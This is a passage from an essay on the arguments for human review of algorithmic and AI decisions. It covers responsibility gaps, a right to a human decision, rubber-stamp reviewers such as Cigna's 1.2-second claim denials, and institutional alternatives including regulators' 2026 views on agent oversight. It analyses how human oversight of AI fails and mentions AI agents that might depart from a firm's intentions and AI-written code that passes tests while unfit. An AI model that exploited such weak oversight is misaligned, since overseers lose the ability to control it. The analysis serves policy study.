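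The grading of A-levels, the main school-leaving exams in England, raised both kinds of complaint in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the exams. *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023) describes how exam boards used an algorithm to generate grades from data that included each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. An outstanding pupil at a school with a poor record could complain that the algorithm used too little information about her own work. She could also complain that other people's results shouldn't limit hers, an objection that would hold even if the grades were accurate on average. The government abandoned the algorithm within days and used teachers' assessments, which judged pupils individually but were markedly more generous.

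### Bias and inconsistency

Critics of discretion worry that officials will make exceptions for people they like. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that when Kentucky judges received a risk assessment tool as part of an attempt to reform bail, they ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so racial disparities grew and total releases didn't rise. *Man and machine* reports a similar concern about sentencing, where being Black correlated with a longer sentence. But some research on child welfare suggests that caseworkers' overrides reduced racial disparities. In the bail study, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm would have, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

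An unprejudiced official can still be inconsistent. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) describes Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's three kinds of "noise", or unwanted variation in judgements. A judge may decide differently because their football team lost at the weekend (occasion noise), some judges are harsher overall than others (level noise), and judges differ over which cases deserve severity (pattern noise). Software that gives the same answer to the same inputs avoids all three, although it may repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

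Some philosophers have opposed the use of equity in court. Kant called it "a mute divinity that must not be heard", and Tasioulas, who defends equity and mercy in judging, notes that Bentham and Hegel were also broadly sceptical. Binns recognises the tension between equity and consistency, and adds that people may get unequal amounts of human judgement. For example, a claimant who sends a persuasive letter to the right person may win an exception that a neighbour in the same position never hears about.

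People can disagree about whether a departure from the rules is equity or bias. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had judges decide a war crimes case, varying the strength of the precedent and the defendant's likeability. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that the judges tended to discount precedent and favour sympathetic defendants, although sympathy was legally irrelevant. It also reports that GPT-4o followed the precedent when given the same case, and *Silicon Formalism* (2026) found that other leading models did much the same. Someone who thinks the law should leave room for compassion may prefer the human judges' approach, but the defendant's victims might not.

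*Silicon Formalism* also describes an experiment in which judges had to work out which state's law applied to a car accident. They again paid little attention to the law, but sympathy didn't influence them this time. People with discretion also may not give each case much individual attention. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, which found that a simple decision tree with only a few cues could accurately model British bail decisions.

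### Authority to make exceptions

AI systems can learn to make exceptions. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that language models applied policies more rigidly than people did, but became more flexible after further training on human decisions. OpenAI's models needed 50 examples, provided these included people's explanations as well as their yes-or-no answers. Google's Gemini models needed about 300. The models are now old, but the result suggests that rigidity depends at least partly on training.

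Defenders of human review can accept all of this and reply that knowing when to make an exception doesn't give anyone the authority to make it. An experienced court clerk might predict a judge's rulings almost perfectly, but the parties don't have a ruling until the judge makes one. Similarly, a system that has read the hospital's letter may correctly predict that most officials would accept the late appeal, but it can't waive the deadline unless the law gives it that power.

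According to Tasioulas, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh accepts replacing human judges with AI in principle if a panel of expert lawyers finds the AI's opinions at least as persuasive as the human judges' opinions. Passing that test would be a good reason to give a system authority, but the lawyers' approval wouldn't make its rulings binding. A legislature could make them binding, for instance by giving a system the power to accept any appeal up to a week late for a serious family reason. Anyone who argues for keeping this authority with people therefore has to explain why the law shouldn't give it to a machine.

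Binns's claim that only people can do individual justice is less secure. People also learn from previous cases, and a language model can respond to reasons that differ somewhat from any it was trained on. Better AI will weaken the claim if individual justice mainly requires noticing unusual reasons and weighing them sensibly, but not if the point is that another person should listen to the claimant and decide whether to bend the rule.

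The argument from authority justifies a human reviewer only where that reviewer can make exceptions. The bail judges couldn't lawfully release a high-risk defendant out of mercy, and many caseworkers have no power to waive a rule. Where reviewers do have that power, an agency could let the system handle routine appeals and have an official decide requests for exceptions, but it would have to tell people that they can ask for one.

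Better AI therefore weakens the informational part of the argument. As systems become able to read more documents and ask more questions, reviewers have fewer facts that the systems lack, and the bail study suggests that many reviewers use such facts badly anyway. Someone with authority is still needed to decide whether to make an exception to a rule, because that need never depended on the system making mistakes.

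## The moral responsibility argument

The third argument for human review is that a human should be morally responsible for any decision that could seriously harm someone. When a decision goes wrong, a company can pay damages, but the person harmed may also want someone to blame, or at least someone who will answer for it. Few people think an AI system can deserve blame, so the reviewer who approved its output seems the natural person to take responsibility.

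### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) sets out two conditions for fair blame. The person must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives in light of them. Philosophers call these the knowledge and control conditions. A driver whose brakes fail because somebody tampered with them meets neither condition.

Ordinary machines fit this scheme well. A manufacturer tells the user how a machine will behave, and the user who switches it on accepts responsibility for what follows. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, that's your fault, but if the candle explodes, Matthias would blame the manufacturer.

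Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns, because nobody wrote the rule that produced a particular output. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, for use in rural areas with no senior pathologist. The programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Suppose it diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient. The programmers made a sensible choice and warned everyone about it. The clinic used the program as instructed and couldn't have known that this result was wrong. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, where nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed.

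In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous weapon that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers may have warned the army of this risk, and in any case they can't predict what a truly autonomous system will choose, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The case for blaming the commanding officer seems stronger, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But unlike a shell, the weapon chooses its own targets, and the more it chooses for itself, the less its orders determine what it does. Blaming the weapon itself is hard to take seriously.

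Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Matthias thought society couldn't do without learning machines, so it would have to change its moral practices and laws.

### What a signature can't supply

A reviewer is supposed to prevent the responsibility gap. If a caseworker can see the evidence and has the power to reject the system's recommendation, but approves a plainly wrong one, they meet both of Matthias's conditions and it's fair to blame them.

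Matthias called this idea the "trivial solution" in a footnote and dismissed it because his cancer program was meant for places without an expert. If an expert were available, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. That no longer holds, because many organisations now use AI alongside experts, to save the experts' time or to improve on their accuracy. These organisations have a reviewer available but may not want to pay for much of the reviewer's attention.

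AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it. If the referee revised it, the agency would look into the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee could change the ruling, but couldn't read much of a transcript in five minutes, and so would mostly have to trust the AI's account of it and sign without knowing the evidence well.

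In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about military systems. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on is "in the loop" but doesn't control the outcome in a way that would justify blaming them. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough (Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026).

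Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not deserve blame if the AI is better at the job. Suppose a radiologist knows from experience that when she and the software disagree, the software is right nine times out of ten. She can then reasonably defer to it unless she can see what it got wrong. If she defers and the patient is harmed, she has done what a careful doctor would do. Sparrow raised a similar worry about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to mark aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if the marking is wrong, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame. So as AI improves, the responsibility gap can reopen even when a conscientious person reviews every case.

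### Tracking and tracing in a loan decision

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to explain what kind of control justifies holding someone responsible. They started from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to processes that include machines, and derived two necessary conditions for what they call meaningful human control.

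The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system can give good results and still fail this test. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

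The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and how it might affect people. That same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan to a nurse because her income dropped for eight months last year. She was on maternity leave and has since gone back to full pay. A loan officer looks at the recommendation and signs the refusal.

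The bank has good reason to care about income, because it wants borrowers to be able to repay. We can check for tracking by changing the facts and seeing whether the output changes with them. If the nurse had lost her job and was still out of work, a refusal might make sense. If the model would give the same answer in both cases, it is responding to the drop in income as the classifier responded to snow. The loan officer can correct this, because the condition applies to the staff and the software together. But she has to know or be able to ask why the income dropped, and the bank has to let her approve the loan.

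Now suppose the officer knows applicants will blame her for refusals, but believes the model already allows for maternity leave. The data scientist who built it knows it doesn't, but assumes loan officers deal with such cases and that the refusals are their responsibility. Neither meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it, and count this as a responsibility gap.

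The bank could fix this by teaching its loan officers what the model gets wrong. It could also make the head of lending learn the model's limits and answer for its refusals, which would satisfy the tracing condition without involving a loan officer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control doesn't require a person close to the decision in time or space, but they doubt that today's military commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough to have that control.

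A decision can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If the bank's executives had deliberately built the model to turn away new mothers, the model would track their reasons and the refusals would trace back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. In such cases, it would at least be clear whom to blame.

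### Doubts about the gap

Some philosophers doubt that the gap exists. Daniel Tigard rejects it in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, and Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human who is responsible for it, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, then nobody is, and it was a mistake to demand someone to blame.

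The second half of the dilemma fits some cases well. Matthias himself describes a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss as it does with other accidents. The wrongly refused loan is different because a loan officer made these decisions before the bank bought its model, and she could be blamed for a careless one. The bank chose to replace her with something that can't be blamed. The nurse can accept that nobody deserves blame for this refusal and still object that the bank set up its lending this way. Tigard's argument doesn't remove that complaint, though it does suggest that the complaint is about the bank's choice and not about a mysterious gap.

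Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that we should sometimes welcome them. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. A doctor with two dying patients and time to save only one will fail somebody, and she may feel guilty for years. She could pass the choice to another person, but that person would then feel the guilt instead. Danaher gives the example of Facebook's content moderators, who spare the rest of us from seeing traumatic material by looking at it themselves. A machine feels no distress, so giving it the choice could spare everyone, but only if we don't then look for a human to blame.

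He limits the argument to tragic choices in which we are confident that the system is reliable and takes the competing moral considerations into account. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, objects that delegating a decision doesn't remove responsibility for it. If hospital managers let a machine divide the budget and something goes wrong, they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting decision wrongs someone. Two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field may do well to appoint an arbitrator, partly so that they no longer have to settle the question themselves.

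This reply is convincing for tragic choices, and it counts against having a reviewer approve each one, since the reviewer would take back the burden that the machine was meant to remove. It applies much less to the nurse's loan, where the bank could have made the right decision without wronging anybody. The argument also looks at the problem mainly from the decision-maker's side. The family of the patient who wasn't saved might prefer a doctor who will face them, even if she did nothing wrong.

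### Taking responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility. They suggest that even if nobody can be blamed after the event, a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous device does.

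People can take on duties by agreeing to them. This is a reply to the obvious objection that people can't make themselves blameworthy by volunteering. A father who confesses to his son's crime isn't guilty of it, but a general or a chief executive can promise to explain what happened, apologise, put things right and resign if necessary, and we can fairly blame them if they break the promise. The people harmed then have someone who will answer to them, even if that person did nothing wrong.

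Sometimes the person who deployed the system does deserve blame for the harm itself. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, an executive who deploys a lending model without testing it is to blame for the refusals that testing would have prevented. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin.

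Blame is harder to assign when a model was deployed carefully. Suppose the head of lending tested the model thoroughly, found that it wrongly refused 1% of good applicants, and adopted it because loan officers had wrongly refused 3%. It would be odd to blame her for each remaining error when she has prevented twice as many. She can tell the nurse that the bank expected about one mistake in every hundred good applications, but that error rate does not explain why the nurse was refused. Matthias thought such statistics did not usefully answer the question of who is responsible.

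Taking responsibility in advance therefore requires someone who chose to deploy the system, understands its limits and can withdraw it. That person doesn't have to be a reviewer. A loan officer would be a poor choice, because she can't order more tests or switch the model off. But a reviewer can take responsibility for the individual decision, provided they have the time, knowledge and power to make a different one.

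Reviewers also have some responsibility for the conditions they agree to work under. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency but can override it. A pilot should check before the flight, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be to blame for a collision he was later powerless to prevent. By the same reasoning, a referee who knows that five minutes is too short should object before signing hundreds of rulings. If the agency ignores the objection and the referee can't afford to quit, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the target.

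### Being judged by a human

A separate argument is that people are owed a human decision about important matters in their lives, however accurate the machine is. Sparrow, writing about war, thinks that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue more generally that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that those who would replace flawed human decision-makers with machines fail to account for them.

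The most thorough examination of whether the law should recognise such a claim is by Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He restricts the question to decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare, hiring and bail, which leaves out many trials. He then considers four possible grounds for the right:

- Accuracy across the whole population.
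- The individual's interest in taking part in the decision and hearing reasons for it.
- The quality of the decision process, including whether it is reasoned and looks at the individual.
- Harmful side effects on society.

Huq finds that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. Accuracy is a reason to prefer a human only when the human is more accurate, which isn't always the case. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer. Taking part in a decision and hearing the reasons for it matter a great deal, but human officials often decide without listening, and an automated process can include a hearing or a chance to respond. Huq also argues that human and machine decisions are less distinct than they look, since people design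 and train the machine, so the real dispute is about when humans should be involved.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". If a risk score is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default will default. He thinks this right would usually deal better with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes his point to be that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

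Someone who believes in a right to a human decision could accept these points about accuracy and still feel insulted by an automated decision. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. A more accurate check would also have got her the housing. But on the dignity argument, she was owed that person's attention even if the check had been right.

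The insult is hard to define precisely. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, argues that the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. The same problem arises outside war. Banks have long rejected applicants under fixed rules, such as a minimum income, without considering them as individuals, and few applicants see that as an attack on their dignity. Whether people feel insulted may also depend on what they are used to. The Regulatory Review suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. But people can get used to being treated badly, so their acceptance wouldn't settle whether those decisions are insulting.

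Even if people are owed human attention, an ordinary reviewer may not provide it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system and neglecting whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. The nurse never meets the loan officer and may not know the officer exists. Five minutes of a stranger's time, mostly spent reading the AI's summary, does little to honour a person's dignity.

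The philosopher Linda Eggert distinguishes problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility in the idea of meaningful human control over lethal systems. Wilson and colleagues see the same three problems in healthcare and finance. One reviewer may not solve all of them. A loan officer who knows lending law well might keep the bank's decisions lawful (compliance) but never speak to an applicant (dignity) and know too little about the model to be fairly blamed for its mistakes (responsibility).

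Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to protect either accuracy or dignity, and proposes involving humans "before, after, and above the loop", either in addition to a human inside it or instead of one. For the nurse, this could mean half an hour with an official with the power to reverse the refusal. She would probably find that more respectful than a signature from someone she never met. But a hearing afterwards can't help someone a weapon has already killed, so the case for a human decision beforehand is strongest where the harm can't be undone.

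## The objection that reviewers become rubber stamps, and the institutional alternative

Every argument for human review assumes that the reviewer examines the case. Someone who signs a file without reading it can't give a court useful reasons or notice that a claimant's circumstances are unusual, and we can fairly blame them for little except not reading it. Critics say that much human review is like this, and that laws requiring it do harm by reassuring people about systems nobody is really checking.

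### Two claims about 41 policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes the fullest case for this view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that say how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the output. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which roughly means the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works and also considers other information.

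Green first argues that people can't do what these policies require of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who clicks "approve". Officials with real discretion often follow wrong recommendations (automation bias) and overrule right ones. The usual remedies for superficial review also fall short. In some studies, explanations of the output made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green thinks the job is close to impossible, because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes.

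Green has good grounds for doubting that review works by default, but not for concluding that it never works. He himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of his other evidence concerns risk scores and similar predictions, since he was writing before language models came into wide use.

His second claim is that requiring review makes flawed systems look acceptable. The Wisconsin court doubted that COMPAS, the risk score used at sentencing, was accurate and fair, but approved its use anyway, relying on judges' discretion. It also upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since there is no point in showing judges a score that can't change a sentence. That is a little unfair to the court, because a score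 can make no difference in one case and still matter in others. But the court did rely on a safeguard that nobody had shown to work.

Some official guidance says that a system's decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. Green replies that if an algorithm needs frequent overriding, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

### 300,000 claims in 100 hours

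One of the best-documented examples of rubber-stamping comes from American health insurance. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer can reject it as medically unnecessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went into a batch that a Cigna doctor could reject without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

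Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reviewing each claim for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 75 doctors working full time for those two months.

Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, that it is a simple matching tool and not AI, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because patients have already been treated. But a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay for the treatment. Policyholders in California sued in July 2023, arguing that their plans promised them a medical director's decision and that clicking through a batch of claims doesn't count as one. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

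The reported figures don't show how many rejections were wrong. If the list was good, careful doctors might have reached the same answer on most claims. The reviews were still rubber-stamping, because a doctor could not have found an exception in 1.2 seconds.

### Why reviewers stop looking

The way Cigna organised its doctors' work explains their rubber-stamping better than a lack of expertise or excessive trust in the technology. They were qualified to question a rejection, and a simple matching tool is unlikely to have overawed them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally in the loop but can't exercise independent judgement in practice. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or any incentive to object.

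Managers control how long reviewers can spend on each file through caseloads and targets. A caseworker who has to clear 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each, so a file that needs an hour takes up the time for eight. If the target counts finished files, the caseworker gets the same credit for a quick approval as for a careful refusal.

Disagreeing with the system also tends to be harder and riskier than agreeing. Green notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This sensibly discourages staff from overriding the system on a whim, but it also gives a tired employee a reason to agree, since agreement needs no paperwork. Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings had the same bias, because the agency would look into a referee's revisions but not the drafts the referee signed unchanged. Someone who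 wrongly overrides the system also bears the blame alone. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people making high-stakes decisions should explain them in their own words, which would make agreeing take some effort too.

The system also influences what the reviewer pays attention to. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw risk scores before making simulated bail or sentencing decisions. People generally don't notice this effect. A reviewer who works from an AI's summary depends on the system even more, because the summary may leave out a fact that would have changed their mind.

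Repetition makes all this worse. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, compares reviewers to hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day and gradually stop responding because nearly all are false. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) recounts Brandwine's interview with The Register, where he said that people repeatedly asked to approve an AI agent's actions will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He calls this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes routine.

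A manager can't tell from a 99% approval rate whether the system is excellent or the reviewers have stopped reading. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend planting known errors among the cases, counting how many the reviewers catch, and recording how long they spend on each case. This would let a company find out fairly cheaply whether its reviewers were any use. Fixing the problem would cost more, because reviewers would usually need more time.

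### When checking means redoing the work

The extra time may use up whatever time the AI was supposed to save. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that this is unavoidable for many uses of general-purpose AI, by which they mean systems built on large language models that will attempt any task described in words. Their main example is policing.

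A narrow AI tool gives a police officer a result such as a risk score or a possible face match. She can judge whether it makes sense, using information the tool doesn't have, without redoing the calculation. But a language model that analyses a case file does the officer's own job. To find a mistake in its analysis, she must either already know the right analysis, in which case she didn't need the AI, or work it out herself, which is the work the AI was meant to spare her. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the full saving and meaningful oversight.

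The rubber-stamp objection is most convincing about omissions. Suppose a model condenses 400 pages of witness statements into two. An officer can check each sentence of the summary against its source page in perhaps half an hour. But if a witness on page 312 gave the suspect an alibi and the summary doesn't mention it, she will find out only by reading the statements.

The argument fails where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. A lawyer can quickly look up whether a case cited in a draft exists, and a programmer can run automatic tests on code. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein which found that AI-written code often passed such tests but still wasn't fit for use. Tests only cover what somebody thought to test, so even here a quick check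 may miss a good deal.

Most office work falls somewhere between these extremes. Suppose an analyst needs three hours to write a report and one hour to check an AI's draft, and has to write one report in five herself because the draft is no good. She then spends an average of 1.6 hours per report instead of three. If checking takes two and a half hours, the average rises to 3.1 and she would be better off without the AI. The AI can therefore be useful even when the reviewer could have produced the analysis herself, contrary to Relins and Birks, who say its contribution is then redundant.

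The dilemma therefore applies only when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, as it may for a police summary in which an omission could send the wrong person to prison. In other cases, the danger is that a manager sees an analyst saving 1.4 hours on each report and decides the analyst could save more by checking it in ten minutes.

### The moral crumple zone

On accountability, Green objects that a weak reviewer may become a moral crumple zone, a term Madeleine Elish took from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the person nearest to the accident.

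One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because the control room indicator showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They mistakenly reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and early accounts blamed them for the accident. But designers, managers and regulators had much more influence over what the operators could see and how well they understood it. People have since applied Elish's idea to AI, for instance to the test driver of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

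Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect match by a facial recognition system. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers for a poor investigation. So did the police chief, who told a television interviewer that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen a technology known to be less accurate on Black faces for the American city with the largest share of Black residents, despite considerable opposition.

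The detective was less helpless than the operators at Three Mile Island. He could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest, and an error rate of 96% was an excellent reason to do so. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but objects that blaming them diverts attention from the people who bought the system. This seems right even if the officers deserved their punishment.

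Human review also lets an agency credit an algorithm when decisions turn out well and blame the employee who reviewed them when they don't. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers get. Green reports that the service promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, described it as merely a "second opinion" for staff to review.

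### Approval before use

Green wants institutional oversight to replace the assumption that human oversight works. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions or banning algorithms altogether.

The agency would start by asking whether the use is acceptable at all. Green thinks some uses should be off limits however accurate the system is, and gives police facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. He argues that good reviewers might even make such systems harder to oppose by making them look safe.

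For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how far it can trust the algorithm. Trust would depend on rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for that task, and on openness about the code, the training data and how developers built the algorithm. The tests should be stricter when a mistake would have more serious consequences. Green combines the two questions as follows.

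| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must then test them together. Green suggests experiments with members of the public first, because they are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who will do the job. The agency could go ahead only if the algorithm improved their decisions and they could oversee it. It would then keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

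Finally, the agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would decide whether to approve it. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses the department's report at a public meeting and can say no. American federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

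Under this procedure, before launching its Universal Credit Advances model, DWP would have had to show that caseworkers could recognise a wrongly flagged request, perhaps by testing them on requests whose correct outcome it already knew. It would also have had to publish the results and persuade Parliament or some other public body to approve the model. The public could then have asked about differences between nationalities before the model flagged anyone. If DWP had skipped the tests, its leaders would have struggled to blame a caseworker later.

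The proposal has some weaknesses. Councillors who receive a long technical report can rubber-stamp it as easily as a caseworker can approve a file. Approval covers only the version the agency tested, which the supplier may replace within months. Green would make an agency prove that an algorithm improves on current practice, but current practice doesn't face a similar test, so a cautious council might keep a bad manual process for years.

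Relins and Birks raise a more basic difficulty. Testing requires a standard of correctness, and they say there isn't an agreed one for open-ended text such as a case summary. They therefore recommend that police pause their operational use of general-purpose AI until suitable tests exist, prefer narrow tools where those would do, and answer to an independent regulator. Relins and Birks are probably too pessimistic about testing. A police force could have officers read 200 complete case files and count how often the AI's summaries left out something important. The officers would be redoing the work, which is expensive, but the force would run the test once for each version of the system, not for every case. An agency can check a sample much more thoroughly than a reviewer can check a daily caseload.

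### Regulators and Amazon in 2026

Several financial regulators and technology companies have recently expressed doubts about reviewing every output. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech to central bankers in Portugal, that a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed" (quoted in Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). Seers (2026) reports for Reuters that the measures under consideration include circuit breakers or kill switches that could halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI caused a collapse.

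Breeden worried partly that many AI agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and make a market panic worse. A reviewer who approved trades one at a time couldn't prevent this, since each trade might look sensible. But she was talking about all the actions of autonomous agents, and someone could agree with her and still want a person to review every refused mortgage.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, published 12 proposed practices for consultation on 10 June (TechInformed, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). In its consultation report, quoted by GMA Network, the FSB said that AI agents pose "a distinct challenge for human oversight" because they might depart from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can step in. The practices are non-binding and still include human review. The law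 firm Freshfields explains that the FSB lists six forms of oversight, starting with human approval of every decision, and expects firms to match the form to the risk. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) had reported that executives at the Bank and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

Banks and insurers had told the Bank of England much the same in late 2025. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. They also said their traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs produce its outputs, wouldn't be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI.

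Brandwine's alternative at Amazon is "accountability end to end". Each AI agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. That employee remains responsible even if they didn't approve the individual action. Amazon also limits what each agent can do and adds automatic guardrails. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents to businesses and would sell fewer if a person had to approve every action. He adds that this commercial interest doesn't make Brandwine wrong about how people behave, and that IBM has also criticised the human in the loop, calling it "liability laundering".

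These proposals overlap with Green's but differ on who decides. Green wants the public to be able to reject a system before anyone uses it, whereas Amazon and the firms at the roundtables would mostly test and control their own systems. Amazon's version could also create a new moral crumple zone. Brandwine says that if his agent writes a script that causes an outage, he is responsible. That is reasonable for a senior engineer who chose to use the agent and understands what it can do, but much less reasonable for a junior employee whose manager told her to run twenty agents at once. British financial regulators already make named senior managers answerable for parts of a firm's business, which is closer to what Green wants.

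### The person whom the averages miss

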